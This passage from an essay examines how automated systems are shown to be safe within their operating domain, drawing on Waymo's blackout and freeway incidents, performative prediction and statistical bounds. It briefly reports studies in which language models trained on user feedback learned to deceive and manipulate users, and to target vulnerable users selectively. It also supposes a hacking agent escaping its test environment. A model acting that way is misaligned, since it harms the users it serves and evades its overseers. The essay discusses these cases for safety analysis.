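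The company had enough staff for an average day and for ordinary variation around it. They were too few in the blackout because all 800 vehicles met the same condition at once. No description of a single vehicle's surroundings can include this problem, so the domain would also need a condition on the whole fleet, such as a maximum number of vehicles waiting for an answer.

### The San Francisco blackout

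On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The vehicles were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed and waited for the answer. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed the usual volume, and response times grew. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

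Waymo had therefore planned for dark traffic lights, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its vehicles drove through more than 7,000 of them that day. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo says that over 96 per cent ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as congestion. In the rest, someone retrieved the vehicle. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, puts the number of retrievals at 63 or more.

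*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. A stationary Waymo vehicle delayed an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city had first asked companies to avoid the area. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine.

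The two accounts differ about when the trouble began. Waymo told the regulator that its vehicles had no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours. But the first fire crew to reach the substation, at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo vehicle blocking traffic and had to move it, though it may have stopped for a reason other than a dark signal. Most of the reports to the city came between 6 and 8 pm, after the service had been suspended, so ending the trips did not clear the streets. SFMTA acknowledges that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the stalled vehicles from those of the blackout.

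CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Waymo's filing instead attributes the delays to the volume of requests. That explanation fits better with the large share of vehicles that continued on their own after a stop. A wider network failure would be worse because the vehicles would get no answers at all.

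Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, adds that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so agents may have had to free certain vehicles before others. A system that handles each request separately can't easily do that. Smith also argues that Level 3 may be a better description of such a vehicle than Level 4 if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help in a way that a human driver would not.

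Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden surges in vehicles' requests about unlit traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that vehicles there send fewer requests. The second change reduces the need for human agents, but it also means that vehicles cross more junctions with unlit lights without a human check.

The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures. Koopman wants proof that the vehicles would handle an earthquake properly. Their case grew stronger on 4 July 2026, when Waymo vehicles were again involved in gridlock during the city's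 celebrations and the mayor asked for statewide standards, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports.

### A layer of safety or a reason not to build

Those who favour human fallback see it as an additional layer of protection. People can interpret a police officer's gesture or a half-closed road that no designer thought of, and even a fallible person catches some of the errors the system misses.

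Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, takes the opposite view in the CBS News report. He says Waymo's vehicles could have pulled over without a mobile connection and would be safer with less human involvement. Remote helpers also make mistakes. Markey's office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, although Waymo says its driving system can reject such suggestions.

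Whether confirmation requests make a fleet safer depends on how often agents prevent errors and how much harm waiting vehicles cause. A company could measure both from its own logs. Outsiders don't know how many requests Waymo's vehicles made or how many changed a vehicle's decision, so they can't judge whether Waymo was right to reduce the requests.

If a system is not safe when the human fails to respond, the proof of its safety must cover the human's response. In the earlier illustration, with one exit every 1,000 hours, undetected exits caused a hundred times as much harm as the proved bound allowed. Failed takeovers would cause just as much if drivers failed to take over in one exit in 100 and one in ten of those failures caused harm. To bring the harm from failed takeovers down to the bound, drivers could fail in no more than one takeover in 10,000, and an experiment with a few dozen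 volunteers cannot show that they meet that rate.

This is a good reason not to build a system that needs a quick human response to stay safe, but a much weaker reason to reject human help altogether. A vehicle that can reach a safe place by itself loses little by asking someone first, as long as it doesn't wait in a junction for the answer and a hurried driver can't cancel its fallback too easily. The UN regulation meets the first condition better than the second.

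On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from freeways after they had repeatedly entered construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. Unlike Level 3 drivers, these specialists have to watch the road the whole time. This avoids the delay of a takeover request but requires sustained attention, which Bainbridge thought people were bad at.

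## Can the system or an adversary push conditions out of the domain?

Many conditions change regardless of what the system does. The San Francisco blackout, for example, would have happened without any robotaxis in the city. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a program that learns to predict crashes from summer data and then encounters snowy roads. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that the prompts people give language models also change after training. Engineers can deal with such drift by monitoring conditions and periodically re-verifying the system.

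The system's own actions can also push conditions out of the domain, or someone can deliberately steer the system outside it. These cases are harder to deal with because the conditions respond to the system, so a record of past conditions may be of little use for predicting future ones.

### When other drivers adapt

If drivers become more aggressive around automated cars, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' example, the earlier test mileage becomes poor evidence of the cars' safety. The cars would have caused this change themselves by being cautious and predictable, because a driver who knows that a car always yields can pull in front of it with little risk.

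There is some evidence that drivers already do this. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used 25,906 driving scenarios recorded by Waymo vehicles to compare 706 cases of a driver cutting in front of the Waymo vehicle with 3,172 cases of a driver cutting in front of a nearby human-driven vehicle. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo vehicle and 9.57 metres in front of the others. The difference was about the same when they compared only vehicles travelling at similar speeds.

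A two-metre difference in the initial gap between cars can matter. Suppose a car pulls in ahead of the example vehicle and immediately brakes. Both are travelling at 51.7 km/h, the median speed of the cars that cut in front of Waymo vehicles, and both brake equally hard. Because the example vehicle starts braking half a second later, the gap shrinks by 7.2 metres. It stops 2.4 metres behind the other car if the initial gap was 9.57 metres, but only 0.4 metres behind if it was 7.58 metres.

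However, gaps below 5 metres were rarer in front of Waymo vehicles (9.1 per cent of cases, compared with 14.4). In 91 per cent of the cut-ins in front of Waymo vehicles, the gap was not closing when the driver cut in, which makes a short gap less dangerous. The study compares cut-ins in front of two kinds of vehicle and does not follow drivers over time, so it can't show that drivers have become more aggressive.

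*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) found that drivers behaved more consistently towards automated vehicles than towards each other. It also reports other researchers' concern that data collected by automated vehicles may be biased. Drivers therefore seem likely to adapt to automated vehicles, but how much is uncertain.

Self-driving car companies also adapt how their cars drive. Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that Waymo's cars, which used to wait politely at stop signs, now drive more assertively. Miles driven before this change are weak evidence about how the current cars behave and how other drivers respond to them.

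### When retraining changes the data again

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Companies usually respond to the resulting change in their data by repeatedly retraining and redeploying the model. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from deploying it gives the same model.

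Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. A large γ means the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, curves sharply around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Each retraining changes the model by at most εβ/γ times as much as the previous one, so the changes shrink if εβ/γ is below 1. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that the data change by less than the model does.

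Suppose a car's software predicts that other drivers will leave a gap of θ metres when they cut in. The car yields more readily when it predicts shorter gaps, and drivers respond by leaving gaps of 4 + 0.5θ. A prediction of 10 metres therefore produces gaps of 9. If the software is repeatedly retrained to predict the latest gap, the gaps shrink to 8.5, then 8.25, and eventually settle at 8. If drivers react more strongly and leave gaps of 1.1θ − 2, the first gap is again 9 metres, but the next ones are 7.9, 6.7 and 5.4, and the decline speeds up.

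A stable model can still be unsafe. In the milder case, retraining settles at a gap of 8 metres. If the safety proof assumes a gap of at least 9 metres, the model accurately predicts conditions outside the proof's domain. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) notes that, even when the stability condition holds, retraining can converge to the model with the highest expected loss on the data that model produces.

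Later work shows that retraining can settle in many more cases. If people respond to whether a prediction is above some cut-off, there may be no stable model, and retraining can alternate endlessly between two models. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this problem by letting the system choose at random among several models. They prove that a wide class of learning methods then produces a stable mixture, however people respond. But stability means only that no other model would have predicted the same data better.

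*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining settle even when the model strongly influences the outcome, provided that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. Suppose a platform promotes videos with high predicted watch times, so people watch a video for 10 minutes because of its quality, plus 1.5 minutes for every minute predicted. Without a penalty, retraining makes the predictions grow without limit. A penalty that halves each new prediction makes them settle at 20 minutes, but people then watch for 40. The platform might still rank its videos correctly, but a self-driving car whose predictions of other drivers' gaps were off by a factor of two could crash.

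Engineers can also use Hardt's analysis to measure the influence. In the example with gaps, the prediction changes by 1 metre and then by 0.5 metres, and the ratio of the second change to the first, 0.5, is the strength of the drivers' response. This works only if nothing else changes in the meantime. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the related problem of detecting when a model's predictions have caused drift in its data.

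### Learners that benefit from changing their inputs

A learning system may also get a better score by changing its inputs. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

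In one simple test of whether a system will change the conditions it operates in, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero. Its best guess for each in the current round is zero, but if it guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the current round's expected squared error, but it can reduce the next round's by up to 1 if the other number has a variance of 1.

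Ordinary training passed the test because each step reduced only the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of the program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Copies that had made their own later tasks easier scored better and were copied more, so the population often failed the test even though the scoring method had not changed. In a second test, a standard algorithm failed in three of five runs even without this selection.

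Moving the copies between environments largely solved the problem in these tests, because a different copy then benefited from each copy's actions. This did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made readers' interests change faster and further. Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation so that readers' interests would respond to recommendations, so we can't infer from the experiment how large the effect would be in a real service.

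*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) found similar behaviour in language models trained on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, and those who then tried it gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which steered users into trying it and giving those higher ratings. In another setting, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to recognise them and behave normally with everyone else.

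Additional safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, although it improved the model's results on safety tests. Filtering the training conversations with another language model worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues accept that the setting with harmful advice is unrealistic. But a test on a random sample of users could easily miss behaviour that affects only one user in 50.

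### Proving that conditions stay inside the domain

Engineers can prevent some exits by including "conditions stay inside the domain" in what they prove. The usual tool is an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. Write x for the current state, π(x) for the controller's action, w for anything else that may happen, and f for the world model's prediction of the next state. A set S is invariant if

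for every x in S and every permitted w: f(x, π(x), w) belongs to S

If S lies inside the operating domain D and the system starts in S, then in the model it never leaves D. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers already prove that controllers will keep robots and drones in a safe region.

Hot brakes show how this works. Suppose the example vehicle's braking figure is accurate only while its brakes are below 300 °C. Each stop from 72 km/h heats them by 20 degrees, and between stops they lose a tenth of their excess over the air temperature. If the excess is E degrees after one stop, it is

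0.9E + 20

after the next. (These figures are again invented.) If E is at most 200, the next value is also at most 200, so this set of states is invariant. With air no warmer than 40 °C, the brakes never exceed 240 °C.

On a route with stops twice as close together, the brakes might lose only a twentieth of the excess each time. The excess then rises towards 400 degrees, so the vehicle's own braking eventually takes it out of its domain, which a proof about a single stop would not show. The engineers could limit the vehicle's speed to 50 km/h on such routes, which reduces the heat from each stop to less than 10 degrees and makes the set invariant again.

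Dalrymple and colleagues also require proofs based on the laws of physics to show that nothing can move the system outside the domain where the theory is accurate. Engineers can use the theory itself to prove this without circular reasoning. To leave the domain, the system would have to take a first step out of it. That step would start inside the domain, where the theory is accurate, and the proof shows that no such step is possible. The theory must be accurate for the whole of every step that starts inside the domain, so engineers need some margin at its edge.

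The method works only for influences that the world model represents. The braking model includes heat but not the habits of other drivers, so the set of brake temperatures can remain invariant while drivers leave shorter gaps every month. Better physics wouldn't solve this. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect physical model can't establish whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. They also advise designers to assume that conditions will shift, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

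Engineers can allow for other drivers' reactions without predicting them. They could prove that the example vehicle is safe at any gap of 5 metres or more. If the car ahead starts at the same speed and brakes no harder than the example vehicle, the half-second delay then limits both to 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h. The proof would hold however drivers adapted, as long as the gap stayed at least 5 metres, but the vehicle would be very slow. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend an extra buffer of at least 2 metres, based on the difference they measured. That would slow the vehicle less, but drivers might adapt to the buffer as well.

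### When someone chooses the conditions

A driver who takes a short gap wants to get ahead and has no wish to crash, which limits how far the behaviour is likely to go. An adversary may want the crash. This undermines any argument that a dangerous condition is too rare to matter. If P(c) is the probability of meeting condition c on a trip and h(c) is the probability that it causes harm, the risk per trip is

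Σ P(c) h(c)

A condition that occurs once in a million trips adds at most one in a million to this risk, even if it always causes harm. But someone who can create the condition doesn't have to wait for it. On a trip that they attack, the risk is

max h(c), over every c in A

where A is the set of conditions they can produce. The probability P(c) no longer appears.

Monitoring also becomes less reliable. In the earlier illustration, the monitor missed 1 per cent of domain exits, a rate that depended on exits of all kinds occurring by chance. An adversary who knows which exits the monitor misses can cause only those. The Good-Turing estimate of unseen conditions also fails, because the next trip is no longer like a random draw from the record. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues report that users circumvented ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of testing.

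It is fair to accept some risk of attack, since attackers are rare too and nobody expects an ordinary car to withstand bricks thrown from a bridge. But the number of attacks depends on what people want and know, so it can rise overnight if a trick spreads online. Every vehicle with the same software may then be vulnerable at once.

Published research on such attacks helps developers decide what A should contain. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt et al., 2018) showed that stickers on a stop sign could make an image classifier misread it in most frames filmed from a moving car. Wang and colleagues distinguish deliberate manipulation of data or sensor readings from failures without an attacker, because investigators need to know which caused an accident.

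Adding sensors helps only if the attacker can't affect them all. One defence is to use three sensors and take the middle reading. Suppose an obstacle is 40 metres away, two sensors report 39.8 and 40.1 metres, and an attacker makes the third report 400. The average is 160 metres, but the middle reading is 40.1. Whatever the attacker does to one sensor, the middle reading is never outside the range of the other two. The engineers can use this bound in their proof, with "at most one sensor is compromised" as a condition of the domain. That condition is more plausible if the sensors are of different types, because one bright light could blind three cameras.

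Some people interfere with self-driving cars only to be annoying. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) calls this "griefing", a term for harassment in online games, and proposes design principles against it. Anchorage Daily News' *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024) describes laughing cyclists who held up a Waymo vehicle by weaving in front of it. In 2025, people in a San Francisco crowd climbed on a Waymo vehicle, and at one point three Waymos had stalled (Wang, *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California*, 2025).

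A self-driving car's safety specification may require it to stop for people in its way. Anyone who knows this can make the car stop where it creates a danger or blocks an ambulance. Developers therefore can't estimate the harm from fallbacks such as this by looking only at those that happen by chance.

An AI system can also cross a boundary that its testers rely on. Suppose a company tests an AI agent's hacking abilities on practice computers and assumes that the agent will not reach any others. If nothing enforces that limit, the agent could break into another company's computers during the test.

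## What evidence does each widening of a domain need?

Developers usually start with a smaller domain than the one they eventually want, collect evidence there, and then add conditions in steps, hoping that experience with the old conditions will be a good guide to the new ones. Sometimes it isn't, as Waymo found when it took its robotaxis from city streets onto freeways.

### Widening in steps

Test pilots have long worked this way. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads in which it can safely fly. The crew of a new aircraft starts well inside the predicted limits and flies a little faster at each test point. Engineers compare the measurements with their predictions before approving the next point.

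One danger is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can break a wing within seconds. When the crew deliberately shakes a wing at a safe speed, the vibration soon dies away. How quickly it does so is measured by the damping, which usually falls as the aircraft approaches the flutter speed. Suppose damping is 6 per cent at 400 knots, 5 per cent at 420 and 4 per cent at 440 (invented figures). If the trend continues, it will reach zero at 520 knots. The team can approve a flight at 460 knots but should stop well short of 520, because damping can also drop abruptly.

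Each test point therefore gives some warning about the next. Driving has a few measurements like this, such as the distance to spare after each stop, but many new conditions give no gradual warning. A robotaxi can drive on city streets for years without showing how it will respond to a row of cones along a freeway lane.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo decides whether its vehicles are ready for a particular operational design domain (ODD). The vehicles must not create an unreasonable risk. Staff review the hardware, the driving behaviour and Waymo's operations, using results from simulation, closed tracks and public roads, along with engineering judgement about the risks of that ODD.

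Waymo also controls who is in the car. In Phoenix, its cars first drove on freeways with a safety driver. In 2024 they began driving there without one, carrying employees at first and paying customers later, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. This order limits the risk to customers, but not to people working on the road.

### Two permissions in California

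A robotaxi company in California needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to drive its vehicles on public roads and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge passengers for driverless rides. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains how the agencies divide the work. The company must identify its operational design domain (ODD) when it applies to the DMV, and it needs the DMV's approval again before it enlarges the area. The DMV must be satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. The company then sends the CPUC a revised passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders find the right car and contact staff during a trip.

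Waymo has gone through both steps four times.

| Area | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Part of the Los Angeles area, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| Further parts of Northern and Southern California | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 |

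The latest widening was by far the largest. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that it covers the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border. The DMV approved a new vehicle, the Ojai, at the same time. A permit sets only the outer limit, and Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that it would expand gradually within that limit (*Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions*).

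When two agencies divide the review of an expansion, some evidence can go unassessed. San Diego's transit agency objected to the latest expansion because stalled robotaxis could block its trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco blackout. CPUC staff replied that safe driving on public roads was a matter for the DMV. But the DMV had approved the expansion a month before the blackout, so its review could not have considered it. The CPUC did ask Waymo in May 2026 how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and accepted the answer.

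California has since made its requirements more specific. Under rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies for commercial deployment. It must also prepare a structured safety case. According to Inside Global Tech, seven kinds of later change require a modified permit, which in turn requires further mileage and documentation.

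Draft rules from the California DMV (2025) required miles with a safety driver to be driven "throughout the intended operational design domain". That wording would stop a company from driving all those miles on quiet streets. A minimum for each type of road would be stricter, because without one a few freeway miles might be enough to cover freeways.

The rules require 500,000 miles in each phase for heavy trucks. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* explains that manufacturers can count up to 400,000 miles driven in other jurisdictions if the ODD was comparable and they have equivalent safety data. Much depends on what counts as comparable, since two desert motorways may have the same weather and speed limit but different roadwork markings.

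### What a clean record proves

Suppose an event happens at random with probability p in each mile. The chance of driving n miles without it is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

which is 5 per cent when pn is about 3. If p were any higher, a clean record would be even less likely. After n miles without an event, engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that

p < 3 / n

If a test covers 50,000 miles without an event, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about one event per 17,000 miles. A test of that length can reveal gross faults, but it provides almost no evidence about serious crashes, so most of that evidence has to come from the rest of the safety case.

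The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in which the vehicles drove. Suppose a company has driven 200 million miles on streets and 2 million on freeways without a certain kind of serious crash. If it pools all the miles, the bound is about one crash in 67 million miles. If it counts only the freeway miles, the bound is one crash in 670,000 miles, which is a hundred times weaker. The pooled figure is correct for a fleet that keeps driving about 100 street miles for every freeway mile, but a passenger on a freeway should rely on the freeway figure.

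In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to deaths. Road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated vehicles were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 vehicles, driving day and night at 25 mph, about 12.5 years.

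That distance no longer looks so large. Waymo's published total was 170 million miles in May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*, and more than 220 million by August. At 50 million miles every three months, a fleet can drive RAND's 275 million in about 16 months. But if only one mile in 100 is on a freeway, as in the illustration, the same fleet needs almost 140 years to drive 275 million freeway miles. The required distance is therefore still a serious obstacle to proving one small part of a domain safe by driving in it.

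### Which evidence transfers

Evidence from the old domain still counts if it concerns something that the widening does not change. Suppose engineers want to raise the example vehicle's top speed from 72 to 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second. On dry asphalt, the vehicle would then travel 15 metres during the half-second delay and 64.3 metres while braking, so it would need 79.3 metres to stop.

The delay depends on the computer and the brake mechanism, so the old measurements still apply. The deceleration of 7 metres per second squared may also be the same, but the engineers need to confirm it with some braking tests at the higher speed, because hotter brakes could be weaker. The old sensor tests showed that the vehicle detects an obstacle 50 metres ahead, but it now has to detect one 80 metres ahead, so the engineers need tests at that distance rather than more at 50.

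When a robotaxi moves from streets to freeways, its record on streets is good evidence that its computers rarely fail and that it recognises other cars. Freeways add closed ramps, long rows of cones beside fast traffic, and police who slow every lane at once. If the street miles include few such situations, even a large number of miles is weak evidence of how the robotaxi will handle them.

A developer can find out what has changed by checking whether each claim in the old domain's safety case depends on something that will be different in the new domain. This works only if the safety case states its assumptions. If the case relies mainly on a low overall crash rate, nobody can tell which part of that rate will carry over.

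### Giving earlier evidence partial credit

Pooling all the miles gives too much weight to those driven in the old domain, while counting only the new miles ignores that earlier evidence. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed a method between these extremes, called conservative Bayesian inference. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), by Zhao, Strigini and colleagues, applies it to automated vehicles.

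In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor states a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate and updates it with each mile of driving. This can make the result too optimistic, because nobody can justify every detail of such a distribution. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a belief they can defend, then uses whichever distribution consistent with that belief gives the worst result.

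For example, suppose that evidence from the design, simulation and the old domain justifies a confidence θ that a vehicle will never cause a certain event in the new domain. If that belief is wrong, the event occurs at some unknown rate q per mile. After n miles without the event, the probability that the next m miles will also be free of it is

(θ + (1 − θ)e^(−q(n + m))) / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−qn))

The assessor uses the value of q that makes this probability lowest, which is an intermediate one. If q were very high, the event would probably have happened already, and if it were very low, the event would be unlikely in the next stage too.

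With θ at 90 per cent, the chance of an event in the next stage is at most the following.

| Length of the next stage | Greatest chance of an event (%) |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the clean miles so far | 0.4 |
| The same as the clean miles so far | 2.6 |
| Ten times the clean miles so far | 7.3 |

Before the vehicle has driven in the new domain, the chance could be as high as 10 per cent. Short stages therefore keep the risk at each step low while the evidence grows. *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) calls this "bootstrapping" and analyses when cautious deployment justifies more extensive operation.

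The result depends heavily on θ. With no initial confidence, the worst case gives no useful bound, because q could be just high enough to cause an event in the next stage. Street miles can justify a high θ only for faults that would also show up on streets. The clean miles and the next stage must also have the same mix of conditions. If a company tests on freeways by day and then starts operating on them at night, it has widened the domain again, and the calculation has to start from a new θ.

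### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that one vehicle on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its vehicles recognised and responded to closures.

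On 18 May, seven vehicles in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The next day it restricted freeway driving again, and riders lost the service in all four of its freeway markets, which by then included Miami.

On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. New software, which Waymo began installing on 16 June, recognized construction zones better and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also slowed a vehicle down if the vehicle might already be inside a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and give vehicles more remote assistance.

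Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July. Both dates may be right if the cars drove without paying passengers at first, but neither account explains the difference. In September, Waymo added freeway rides in Austin.

Vehicles then began entering closed lanes again. According to Rivers, the later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three vehicles drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the next day, another vehicle tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. That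 vehicle briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Waymo says that none of the 11 closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury.

On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo from California freeways, for driverless tests as well as passenger trips. The department called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents had happened despite the corrections Waymo made after May. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day. On 19 November, it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems.

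Before the DMV lifts its freeway restriction, Waymo has to show that its vehicles recognise roadworks, emergency vehicles and similar situations within their operational design domain (ODD), and that they react safely. The DMV has given no date for lifting the restriction, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. At the end of November, Waymo was keeping its vehicles off freeways as an interim remedy while it worked on a permanent one.

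It is hard to tell how much the June software helped. The first recall report describes 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the later documents list 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. By the later period the fleet had grown and served more cities, so the rate per freeway mile may have fallen. But Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the first period. Outsiders can't work out either rate without the freeway mileage for each period.

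The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day, seven on another and three on a third. The rule of three treats every mile as an independent trial, but vehicles with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same row of cones, so 100 vehicles passing one closure provide much less evidence than one vehicle passing 100 different closures.

The closure would be a better unit than the mile. If Waymo's vehicles handled 300 different closures without entering any, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one entry in 100 closures. On a freeway network with 50 closures a night (an invented figure), that would still allow an entry every other night. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the vehicles would have to handle 30,000 closures without entering any.

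### A good average with a bad part

Waymo's overall crash record is good. In summer 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research group, found that Waymo vehicles crashed 68 per cent less often per mile than human drivers and were much less likely to be the vehicle that struck the other one (Domonoske, *Are robotaxis finally here?*). Waymo itself reports 95 per cent fewer serious crashes.

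The IIHS comparison includes human drivers who were behaving very badly. Domonoske notes that many safety experts would prefer a comparison with professional drivers, or at least with people driving carefully. That would make the advantage smaller, but a 68 per cent reduction is large enough that some advantage could remain.

The freeway ban is compatible with this record. Write wᵢ for the share of miles driven in part i of the domain and rᵢ for the crash rate there. The overall rate is

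r = Σ wᵢ rᵢ

so a small part of the domain has little influence on the total. Suppose human drivers have three crashes per million miles on every type of road. A robotaxi has 0.9 on streets and nine on freeways, where it drives one mile in 100. Its overall rate is

0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 9 ≈ 0.98

or 67 per cent below the human rate, although on freeways it crashes three times as often as people do. If it stopped using freeways altogether, its advantage would rise only to 70 per cent. (These rates are invented, and nothing suggests that Waymo's real freeway crash rate is this high.)

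A crash rate can also improve while a developer adds dangerous conditions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, accidents involving Waymo vehicles in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. If most of the extra miles are on familiar streets, they lower the average crash rate without providing evidence about freeways.

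The DMV was also concerned about events that a crash rate does not count. None of the autumn entries led to a collision, so they add no crashes, and any freeway miles driven on those trips lower the rate slightly. But each entry took a vehicle into an area where people might have been working on foot, and whether anyone is hurt then depends partly on where they happen to be standing. If one entry in 200 injured a worker (another invented figure), there would still be about an 89 per cent chance of no injuries in 24 entries.

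The regulator had good reason to treat the entries as evidence in themselves, because they are far more frequent than injuries and so reveal a fault much sooner. But it is hard to judge how dangerous each one was. In a simple count, an entry at walking pace into an empty lane weighs the same as one at speed past a road crew.

### Does the evidence have to come from the public?

Robotaxi companies argue that their vehicles improve with more driving because it gives them more information to learn from. David Margines, Waymo's head of product management, told Domonoske that the vehicles are not perfect and that the company is working on how they respond to unusual situations.

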